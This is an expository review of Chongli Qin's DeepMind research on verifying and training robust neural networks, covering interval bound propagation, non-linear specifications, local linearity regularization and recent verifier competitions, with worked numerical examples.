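# Chongli Qin's research on verifying neural network specifications

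## Qin's career, DeepMind's programme and interval bound propagation

Chongli Qin is a machine-learning researcher. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, she worked on verifying neural networks, mostly between 2018 and 2020. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on data. It may do well on thousands of test cases and still fail on an input nobody tried. Qin and her co-authors looked for ways to prove that a network meets a stated condition on every input in some range, to train networks that meet it, and to find inputs that violate it. All the papers have several authors and present their joint views.

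### Career

Qin worked on protein statistics before she turned to verifying neural networks. She studied mathematics and scientific computing at Cambridge and then took a doctorate in bioinformatics, according to the speaker biography for *Responsible Innovation*, a lecture by Qin and Gabriel that DeepMind put online in July 2020. In *Power law tails in phylogenetic systems* (2018), Qin and Lucy Colwell of the University of Cambridge addressed a flaw in the statistical methods biologists use to predict protein structure. Those methods treat protein sequences as independent, although many share ancestors. Qin and Colwell argued that shared ancestry leaves a distinctive mark in the covariance matrix, so an analyst can tell which parts of the signal ancestry has corrupted.

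Qin's machine-learning papers start in 2018. ML Anthology's index page *Qin, Chongli* lists seven conference and journal papers from 2019 to 2023. She is first author of three, one each on non-linear specifications, local linearization and generative adversarial networks. Her 2025 paper with Jost Tobias Springenberg, cited in *PriFT* (2026), is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected data.

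### DeepMind's programme

In March 2019, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues set out the aims of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, whose seven members included Qin, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*. They used "bug" in the programmer's sense of any behaviour that departs from the specification. Machine-learning practice at the time was to train on one set of data and test on another, which measures average performance but gives little information about the worst case. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. When each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same classifier is more than 99% confident that the photograph shows a race car.

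The group pursued the problem in three ways: adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification. Adversarial testing deliberately searches for cases where a system fails. The group had applied it to image classifiers and to agents that learn by trial and error. Some agents navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as humans on average, but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. The search found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed. Robust learning builds the specification into training. Formal verification proves that a network meets its specification, which testing cannot do.

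Qin's papers cover all three parts of the programme. The MultiTargeted attack is a method of adversarial testing, while interval bound propagation and local linearization are methods of robust learning. Her work on non-linear specifications belongs to formal verification, and Kohli and colleagues cited it as extending the field beyond small image perturbations. Her papers outside the programme include the 2020 paper on training image generators and two from 2023 listed by ML Anthology, one on evaluating generative models and one on the dynamics of gradient descent, the usual method of training a network.

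Qin argued for this approach to a wider audience in *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, her talk at the online conference EAGxVirtual in 2020. She argued that a model inherits whatever biases and accidents its data contain unless its designers specify otherwise. In the discussion afterwards she called regulation very important, because a classifier can beat the metrics people care about "and still behave in [totally] unexpected ways". She thought metrics would always be flawed, and that nobody can know before deployment whether testing has been sufficient. She therefore advised deploying on a small scale, writing new specifications for the problems that surface, and only then expanding. She considered long-term risks equally important, but her professional opinions were about the near term, where she could write down the formulas.

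She also told the audience that her team existed to make sure every algorithm DeepMind deployed went through specification checks. That goal went far beyond what the group could prove. The networks in the paper on interval bound propagation had at most 17 million parameters, and most of the proofs concerned small images. A more basic obstacle, which Kohli and colleagues listed among the open problems, is that people often cannot state precisely what correct behaviour is.

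### The basic terms, on one classifier

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits is given an image of an eight from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images 28 pixels square. Its input is a list of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Its output is ten logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The network's answer is the digit with the highest logit.

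A specification is a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in a stated set. Its general form is F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the input and y the output. For our image, the set contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by no more than a perturbation radius, written ε. F is the logit of a wrong digit minus the logit of "eight". There are nine wrong digits and so nine conditions. If all nine hold across the set, no allowed change can raise another digit's logit above that of "eight". An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err. For colour photographs, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, researchers usually give the radius as a fraction such as 8/255.

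One can try to falsify the specification or to prove it. Falsification means searching for a single input that makes F positive. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random image in the allowed set and computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. It changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, returns to the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after such an attack. In their slides *Responsible Innovation & Artificial Intelligence*, Qin and Gabriel (2020) stress that this number depends on the attacker's effort. More steps, more random starts or a better optimiser can only lower it towards the true worst-case accuracy, so an evaluator should prefer the lowest figure available.

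Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that withstood 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts at radius 0.1. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

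Adversarial training uses PGD at each step to search for the worst version of each training image, then trains the network on the images it finds. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this the standard defence. It works well against known attacks, but PGD can miss the worst version of an image, so the method doesn't guarantee that the network is robust.

Verification is a mathematical proof that the specification holds for every input in the set. Complete verifiers settle every case given enough time, but in the worst case they have to check an enormous number of possibilities. Incomplete verifiers are faster and their proofs are always valid, but they may fail to prove a specification that is true. Most of them use a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce, which is hard to search, with a larger convex set that contains it and on which a solver can bound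 the worst case. If the larger set contains no violation, neither does the original. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved the classification correct under every allowed perturbation.

Gowal and colleagues report errors instead of accuracies, which reverses the bounds. The error under PGD is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the verified error is an upper bound.

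### How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a box, which is about the crudest relaxation there is. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit in each layer and discards all information about how the units vary together. The arithmetic is decades old, and Matthew Mirman and colleagues had already trained networks with it. Gowal and colleagues, a team of nine on which Qin was fifth author, contributed a training recipe that made IBP competitive with far more elaborate methods.

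A network alternates linear layers with simple non-linear functions, and IBP needs a rule for each. For a linear layer it describes each interval by its centre μ and its radius r (half its width). The layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, so the new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the same matrix with all minus signs removed. The signs disappear because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction does the most harm. The usual non-linear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It never decreases as its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to the lower limit and to the upper limit. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

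A toy network shows both how the proof works and how loose its bound is. The two inputs are both 0.5, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. The hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The wrong class's score minus the true class's score is h₁ − h₂, which must stay at or below zero.

- The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
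- The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1 and radius 0.2. It lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU changes nothing.
- The score is therefore at most 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

At radius 0.1 the bound is negative, so the proof succeeds, but the bound is looser than the true maximum of −0.8. The box includes h₁ = 0.2 together with h₂ = 0.8, which no input can produce. The value of h₁ reaches 0.2 only at the inputs (0.6, 0.4), where h₂ is 1.0, and h₂ falls to 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4), where h₁ is 0. For this network, the IBP bound at radius ε is 4ε − 1 and the true maximum is 2ε − 1, so the gap grows with the radius. IBP therefore cannot prove the specification beyond a radius of 0.25, although the specification holds up to 0.5.

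Some of the slack is avoidable. A classifier's last layer and the subtraction of one logit from another are both linear, so one can merge them into a single linear step before computing any bound. Suppose the toy network's wrong logit were h₁ + 2h₂ and its true logit 3h₂, so that their difference is still h₁ − h₂. Separate bounds would put the wrong logit at 2.6 or less and the true logit at 2.4 or more. The difference could then be as high as +0.2, and the proof would fail. Merging first gives an upper bound of −0.6 again. Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer. On their small MNIST network at radius 0.4, it cut the verified error by 3.88 percentage points with a softplus loss, and by less on larger networks.

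### Training with the bound

Because the bounds are cheap and differentiable, they can go straight into the training loss. IBP first assembles a set of worst-case logits, with the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The loss then has two parts:

L = κ · (loss on the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits).

Both parts use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The weight κ starts at 1 so that the network first learns the plain task. κ then falls to a final value, usually 1/2.

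The radius also has to grow gradually. Training begins at ε = 0 and raises it linearly to the target, or somewhat past it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the final training radius was 10% above the one to be certified. Without the gradual increase, no MNIST network at radius 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for labelling every image a "1". This is because each linear layer multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights, so the intervals become extremely wide in a large network that has not yet adapted.

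A box describes the possible outputs of an arbitrary network poorly, and earlier work had suggested that good verified accuracy needed tighter relaxations that take more computation. Yet after IBP training the box fits well. The loss contains the bound itself, and one way gradient descent can lower the bound is to remove the structure that made it loose. If h₁ in the toy network has an adjustable weight a, the score is a·h₁ − h₂. For any a between 0 and 1, the true maximum stays at −0.8, while the IBP bound is 0.2a − 0.8. Shrinking a to zero closes the gap without improving true robustness, and it also removes a feature the network might have needed for something else.

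Gowal and colleagues trained a small network with two inputs on 13 points and sampled inputs densely to trace the region of outputs it could reach. The IBP box was much larger than this region at first but tightened around it as training went on. For full-sized networks, they compared the error that IBP alone could certify with the result of a mixed-integer solver, a complete verifier that they stopped after ten minutes per image. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the figures were 8.21% for IBP and 8.05% for the solver, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they were 68.44% and 67.96%. The agreement was worse on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. The close agreement holds only for networks trained with IBP, so IBP remains weak for auditing finished networks that were trained without it.

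### Results

The table gives the main IBP results next to the earlier published verified errors used for comparison in the paper. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Test set and radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Verified error | Earlier verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
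| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |

The MNIST result at 0.3 is the most impressive. It cuts the verified error by more than half, and the PGD figure shows that the true worst-case error cannot be much lower than the certified one. The gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is real, but the choice of baseline makes it look somewhat larger. The 78.22% baseline comes from Eric Wong and colleagues, who trained with a tighter relaxation. Dvijotham and others at DeepMind had already reached 73.33%, though at a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

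At a radius of 2/255, IBP did worse than the method of Wong and colleagues, who had published a verified error of 46.11%, almost four points lower. When Gowal's team retrained that method on their own architectures, it came out level with IBP (49.96%). In the team's experience, the tighter relaxation used by Wong and colleagues works better at small radii but degrades quickly at large ones. The retrained version had a verified error of 26.92% on MNIST at 0.3.

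IBP was also fast. For the small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues. This speed let the team train bigger networks and tune them more thoroughly. The headline CIFAR-10 results still required a lot of computation, with networks trained for 3,200 passes in batches of 1,600 images on 32 of Google's tensor processors. A shorter run of 350 passes, in batches of 50, reached a verified error of 71.70%. Anyone trying to reproduce the headline 67.96% with ordinary computing resources would probably get a result closer to 71.70%.

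IBP lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified network misclassifies half of them, compared with 16.66% for a conventionally trained network. The authors found that the first-layer filters of their certified networks were extremely sparse and inferred that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, which is why they preferred larger models. The sparsity is consistent with the toy example, where the easiest way to get a tight bound was to discard a feature.

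They trained their largest network, with 1.8 million hidden units, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255 the verified error was 93.87%. Always giving the same answer would produce an error of 99.9%, so the bound is somewhat informative, and they knew of no earlier proof of this kind on ImageNet. But the network also misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered pictures, against 48.84% after ordinary training. An adversarially trained network, for which they had no proof, misclassified 70.03% of the pictures under PGD attack, fewer than the certified network got wrong with no attack. They suggested using tighter but slower relaxations alongside IBP early in training, when the boxes are loosest.

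## Proving properties beyond fixed labels

IBP and the methods it competed with all prove that the correct label keeps the highest logit, but people often need to prove a different property. In a driving system, mistaking a dog for a cat is acceptable, but mistaking a tree for another car is not. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), joint first authors Qin and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and their colleagues extended verification to conditions that account for such differences.

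### Three specifications that are not linear

Most earlier verifiers required a specification of the form F = c·y + d ≤ 0, where F is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant. Such a sum is equivalent to one more linear layer, so a verifier can add it to the end of the network and bound it with its existing methods. Verifiers could also handle curved activation functions inside the network, because each acts on a single unit and can be relaxed separately. The softmax is harder because each probability it produces depends on all the logits and can't be written as a weighted sum of them. Products of outputs raise the same difficulty.

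Qin and colleagues studied three conditions of this kind. One limits how far a classifier's answer may stray in meaning. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the true label i and another label j, and P(j|x) the probability the network gives to j. The expected semantic distance must stay below a threshold:

Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j|x) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the threshold, not the perturbation radius as it was earlier. The distances between the ten CIFAR-10 classes came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The distance from cat to dog is 0.13, and the distance from cat to truck is 0.28.

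The next condition comes from physics. A pendulum with friction loses energy, so a network that predicts its motion should never predict a gain. The pendulum's state consists of its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. With mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, the energy and the specification are

E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω²  and  E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω),

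where the primed values are the network's prediction for the next time step. The inequality is quadratic and involves inputs as well as outputs.

The last condition concerns a system that reads N handwritten digits and adds them up. Errors in single digits matter only through the total. If the true digits are i₁ to i_N, the expected error of the sum must satisfy

Σ |Σₙ (jₙ − iₙ)| · Πₙ P(jₙ|xₙ) ≤ ε,

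where the outer sum runs over every combination of labels the network might assign. The main experiment used two digits and allowed an expected error of 1.

### The proof method

A specification is *convex-relaxable* if an efficient procedure can take the bounds on inputs and outputs and return a bounded, closed convex set containing every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y). For any such specification, the proof has four steps.

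1. Compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, layer by layer. IBP is one way to do this.
2. Relax each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 the unit passes its input on, and if u ≤ 0 its output is zero. Otherwise, replace the bent line by the triangle around it, so that for an input x the output a need only satisfy a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).
3. Replace the specification by its convex set.
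4. Maximise z over everything these constraints allow. If the maximum is below zero, accept the specification as proved.

As with any convex relaxation, the constraints allow everything the real network can do, so a maximum below zero rules out a violation. Because the set is convex, a solver can find the global maximum over it instead of stopping at a local one.

The triangle keeps some of the information IBP discards about how units vary together. For the toy network used above to explain IBP, it gives a bound of 3r − 1 at perturbation radius r, halfway between IBP's 4r − 1 and the true maximum of 2r − 1. This extends the proof from a radius of one quarter to one third.

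What was new was the third step. For the semantic condition, one multiplies both sides by the softmax's denominator, which is always positive, and gets

F = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ) · (dⱼ − ε) ≤ 0.

Only the exponentials are still non-linear. Between l and u, the exponential curve lies below its chord, the straight line joining its two end points. So the method replaces exp(y) by a new variable α that may lie anywhere between the curve and the chord:

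exp(y) ≤ α ≤ exp(l) + (y − l) · (exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l).

This region is convex. The implementation replaces the curve with a set of tangent lines, so the problem becomes a linear program, which is easier to solve.

For quadratic conditions, the method collects the number 1, the inputs and the outputs in one vector v, and writes all their pairwise products in a matrix X = vvᵀ. The specification is then linear in X, but the equation X = vvᵀ is difficult to handle, so the method replaces it with weaker constraints. The entry of X that represents vᵢ² can be at most (l + u)vᵢ − lu, the chord of the square between vᵢ's bounds l and u, and similar linear bounds apply to the other products. X − vvᵀ must also be positive semidefinite, which means that for any weighted sum of the variables, the square computed from X is at least as large as the sum's actual square.

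The semidefinite condition takes a lot of computation and helped little on the pendulum. It raised the share of test cases proved by 0.9 percentage points at radii up to 0.02 and by 4.8 points at larger radii. The chord loosens quickly as the interval widens. Its largest distance from the square is (u − l)²/4, so doubling the interval's width quadruples the error.

### A three-class example

For an image of a cat and a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck, the distances are 0, 0.13 and 0.28. The threshold is 0.23, the value used for CIFAR-10. Subtracting it from the distances gives weights in F of −0.23 for cat, −0.10 for dog and +0.05 for truck, so only the truck logit can push F upwards.

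Suppose bound propagation has established that cat's logit is at least 1 and dog's at least 0. If truck's logit is at most 2, then

F ≤ −0.23·e¹ − 0.10·e⁰ + 0.05·e² = −0.625 − 0.100 + 0.369 ≈ −0.36,

and the specification is proved. If truck's logit may reach 3, the last term grows to 1.004 and the bound becomes +0.28. That proves nothing either way. Logits of 1, 0 and 3 would indeed break the condition, but the network may never produce them together.

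The chord doesn't loosen the bound here, because the worst case is at the ends of the intervals, where the chord meets the curve, but it does when the rest of the network keeps a logit in the middle of its range. For example, if truck's logit can lie between 0 and 2 and is actually 1, the chord allows a value of 4.19, while the exponential is 2.72.

The threshold is lenient. The case just proved includes the logits 1, 0 and 2, for which the network calls the cat a truck with 67% probability. If all the remaining probability is on cat, the condition fails only when the probability of truck reaches about 82%. Confusing one animal with another never violates the condition, because no two animals in the distance table are more than 0.22 apart. Even a network that labelled every cat a frog with full confidence would pass. Qin and colleagues chose the threshold to treat animals as alike and vehicles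 as alike, but this makes a high proved share on this specification a much weaker guarantee than the same share for ordinary robustness.

### How much the proofs missed

The method is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true specification. To gauge how often this happened, the authors searched for violations by running PGD on F itself, with 20 random restarts. The true share of test cases that meet the specification lies between the share they could prove and the share for which the search found no counterexample, so a small gap means the proofs missed few of the cases that meet it.

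For the semantic condition, the gap was under 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255. This is a very good result, partly due to how the networks were trained. Qin's team trained their image classifiers with the method of Wong and colleagues, which makes networks easier to verify, and they note that networks trained in the standard way are generally not verifiable.

The digit-sum results are less clear because the paper gives two sets of numbers for what should be the same experiment. In the main text, the gap for two digits is under 1.5 points at radii up to 2/255 and about 13 points at 6/255. In the appendix, it is 4.2 and 19.9 points for two digits and supposedly the same network. The larger pair is safer to rely on. The method also weakens as the sum gets longer. In the appendix, the gap at 2/255 is 14.1 points for three digits and 26.1 for four. The authors suspected that the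 cause was the products of probabilities, for which their relaxation is loose. A fourth specification, which forbids a digit classifier from becoming too certain, had a gap of 19.9 points at 2/255 and close to 44 at 6/255.

The pendulum has only three state variables, so the researchers could compare their proofs with a brute-force check on a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the convex method proved the energy condition for 70.00% of test cases, while the grid check found no violations in 73.98%. The grid check doesn't cover the space between points, so 73.98% is an upper limit on the share of cases that satisfy the condition. The convex method was about ten times faster.

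The reported gap at a radius of 0.06 is 22.05 points, which leads to a second inconsistency. According to the paper, these tests used the pendulum network called model A, which elsewhere in the paper has a proved share of 64.16% at that radius. Adding the gap would put the exhaustive figure at 86.21%, higher than at 0.02, which is impossible because a larger radius only adds inputs that might fail. The other pendulum network, model B, had a proved share of 34.53%, which would put the exhaustive figure at a plausible 56.58%, so the whole comparison may belong to model B. Both inconsistencies remain in the version published at ICLR 2019.

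### Does verification pick out the better model?

Qin and colleagues also claimed that a more verifiable model is better at its task in ways that ordinary testing does not detect. To support this, they compared two models for the pendulum and two for CIFAR-10. They announced such a comparison for every specification but reported none for digit sums.

The pendulum experiment compared two models. Model B learned only to minimise the error of its next prediction, while model A's training also penalised wrong energies and, separately, any increase in energy. Model A had the larger error on the usual single-step test, 0.072 against 0.054. Qin and co-authors call these errors similar, though model A's is a third higher. When each model had to predict 200 steps in a row from its own output, model A followed the simulated pendulum much more closely. Its predicted pendulum came to rest hanging straight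 down, while model B's went on swinging. Model A also had the higher proved share, 64.16% against 34.53%, so in this case the proved share was a better guide to long-run accuracy than single-step error.

For CIFAR-10, the proved shares were 93.5% and 84.3%. The evidence that model A was also better comes from pictures of the decision boundaries on planes through three vehicle images. Model B's plane contains more regions labelled as animals. The authors did not measure how common such regions are.

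This is weak evidence for a general claim. Each property is tested on only one pair of models, and the two models in each pair were trained differently. Training with an energy penalty would probably improve long predictions even if nobody verified the model afterwards. The pendulum example shows that a specification can reveal a fault even when the standard metric ranks the faulty model higher, but it doesn't show that proof was needed to find the fault, since counting energy violations on test data might also have separated the two models.

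### Limits, and the larger aim

The largest network in these experiments had 860,000 parameters and took 3 to 10 seconds per image to verify. The pendulum network, which needed the slower semidefinite solver, had only 120 parameters.

The proofs were also limited to small neighbourhoods of test points. Ideally a specification would hold for every reasonable input, but nobody can say exactly which images are reasonable pictures of a digit. Qin and colleagues therefore assumed that inputs close to a valid example are valid too.

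They saw the work as a step towards what they called "specification-driven AI", in which a developer supplies training data and specifications written in a high-level language, and a general-purpose system returns an accurate model that meets those specifications. Their paper dealt with checking finished models, and they recommended training models to meet non-linear specifications as future work.

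Qin contributed to two more verification papers in this period. ML Anthology lists Dvijotham as first author of both. *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (2019) is about when a verifier's bound is exact. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) covers guarantees for classifiers that average their answers over random noise.

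### Splitting the problem

The 2019 method had no fallback when its relaxation was too loose. Branch-and-bound provides one by splitting a unit's range in two, bounding each half separately, and splitting again any part it cannot yet prove. Each split tightens the chords. Over the range 0 to 2, the exponential's chord is 1.48 too high at the midpoint, but after a split at 1, the two new chords are 0.21 and 0.57 too high at their midpoints.

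Verifiers had long split ReLU functions at zero, because the function is a straight line on either side. Other functions have no such obvious splitting point. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) computed good splitting points in advance, choosing those that leave the least area between the upper and lower straight-line bounds, and stored them in a table. They also treated the specification as part of the network's computation, so a square or a product in the specification needs no separate theory. On one network built from sine functions, the share of proved cases rose from 4% to 60%. Their method is now part of α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier in recent competitions.

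### Specifications tied to data points

Tighter bounds do not widen the narrow scope of verification. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) objected to certifying neighbourhoods of known examples, a practice they called "data as specification". A new handwritten digit usually lies further from its nearest training image than an adversarial example does, so a neighbourhood large enough to contain the new digit would also contain adversarial examples. On MNIST, certified neighbourhoods of training images covered none of the test images.

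They proposed instead to describe a class by a pattern of units that are active or inactive for most of its members, and to prove that every input with that pattern receives the right label. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. But the specification comes from the network being verified, so if the network has learned to recognise the wrong feature, the pattern will contain that feature too.

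The criticism applies fully to the semantic and digit-sum conditions, but much less to the energy condition. Friction removes energy in every state of the pendulum, not just those near test points, and its three-dimensional state space is small enough to cover completely. For properties like this one, verifying only near data points was convenient but not necessary.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

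Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and Vibecheck finished close behind (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

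The verifiers now share a language for stating problems, which is one ingredient of specification-driven AI. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) gave it a precise grammar and meaning in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Users can multiply variables and include several networks in one query, so they can write the pendulum's energy condition directly. The language has no exponential function, so for the semantic condition they would have to include the softmax in the network file. The condition would then be a weighted sum of the outputs.

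The closest successor to the pendulum experiment is a benchmark from power engineering. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the verifier must show that the predictions nearly satisfy physical laws containing squares, sines and cosines. These networks have up to 680,000 parameters, compared with 120 for the pendulum network. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted 6. Another benchmark requires verifiers to prove safety conditions over a controller's entire bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions, rather than over neighbourhoods. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, on networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

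On a new set of 50 non-linear problems about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 refutations. Two other tools each reported 17 refutations, so each must have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. Rounding is the likely cause. Verifiers' proofs often assume exact real numbers, whereas networks run on rounded ones, and the 2026 rules accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 0.0001 without penalising a tool that had claimed a proof. Whether a property holds near the boundary may therefore depend on how the numbers are rounded.

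The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but some of them let only a single pixel change. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty when the set of inputs is that small. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify. One benchmark tests two small vision transformers, which classify images and have at most 76,000 parameters. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the benchmark's 200 properties, while a lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark may fail to expose a faulty verifier as a result.

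## Training and testing for robustness without a proof

The classifiers that best resisted attacks in 2019 were too large for verifiers to prove much about. That year, Qin worked on two papers that didn't rely on proofs, one on training such networks and one on testing them. Both use the observation that a robust network is almost linear near a training image.

### Gradient obfuscation

Adversarial training is slow because every PGD step needs another backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of taking fewer steps. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per update. The networks trained with one or two steps classified about 84% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under the strongest attack in the study. Accuracy under that attack was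 45.91% with four steps and 46.14% with sixteen.

The networks trained with one or two steps were hard to attack with a short search, but they were not robust. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. The loss around each image becomes so jagged that the gradient at the starting point gives almost no information about where the loss is high. A short search then ends on harmless images and the training loss falls, but the radius still contains harmful images, which a longer search with many random starts finds.

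### Training for local linearity

Let ℓ(x) be the network's loss on an image x, and δ a perturbation. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) gives a straight-line prediction of the loss at x + δ, namely ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x). The local linearity measure γ is the largest error this prediction makes within the perturbation radius ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum is over every allowed δ. In the five networks above, γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. For scale, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

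A small γ limits how much damage a perturbation can do. To see this, add and subtract the straight-line term in the change of loss:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)].

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality), and the bracket is never larger than γ. Therefore

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

If both terms on the right are small for every allowed δ, no perturbation can raise the loss much. Qin and her co-authors turned the two terms into penalties and trained on

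L = ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights chosen by trial. They called the method local linearity regularization (LLR). Each training update has four steps.

1. Compute the ordinary loss on a batch of images, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Start from a random perturbation and take a few PGD steps that increase the error of the straight-line prediction. The result is an estimate of δ*.
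3. Add the two penalties, evaluated at that perturbation, to the ordinary loss.
4. Update the weights to reduce the total.

LLR searches for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line, which takes fewer steps than adversarial training's search for the point where the loss is highest. LLR assumes a smooth loss, so the team replaced ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it.

The inequality would certify robustness if γ were known exactly. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a change of at most 0.2 anywhere within the radius, and γ is 0.1. The loss can then never exceed 0.5, which leaves the correct class with at least 61% probability and so proves the classification. But nobody can compute γ exactly for a large network. PGD estimates it by searching, which can return a value below the true maximum but never above it. If the search missed a narrow spike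 in the surface, the true γ might be 1. The loss could then reach 1.4, where the correct class has only 25% probability. The training objective gives even less of a guarantee, because it penalises the gradient term only at δ*, while the bound depends on that term's largest value over the whole set. LLR therefore doesn't provide a certificate, and the evidence for it has to come from attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

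For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the team used several methods to train networks with the same architecture. CURE, an earlier method, penalises the curvature of the loss. TRADES, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. The untargeted attack searches for any wrong answer, while MultiTargeted searches for each wrong class separately.

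| Training method | Unaltered images | Untargeted attack | MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR ranks first under the stronger attack, but adversarial training ranks first under the weaker one. Qin and colleagues took the small drop between the two columns as a sign that LLR avoids obfuscation, though the drop for TRADES is even smaller. LLR's lead over TRADES depends on which TRADES network is used. The one that the TRADES team had published, which has a different architecture, reached 52.58% under the same attack, 0.23 points (23 images out of 10,000) behind LLR. Qin and colleagues accordingly describe LLR in the abstract as matching the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

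On ImageNet at 4/255 the gain was much larger. LLR scored 47.0% under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and it was also more accurate on unaltered images (72.7% against 69.2%). LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 of Google's tensor processors, while adversarial training took 36. The team evaluated all ImageNet networks on only the first 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about 1.6 points on each figure, too little to explain a lead of 7.3. A more serious limitation is that they did not run the MultiTargeted attack, which has to go through 1,000 labels and could have taken several days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10 that attack had lowered LLR's accuracy by another 2 points and adversarial training's by more than 5, so both ImageNet figures under attack are probably too high.

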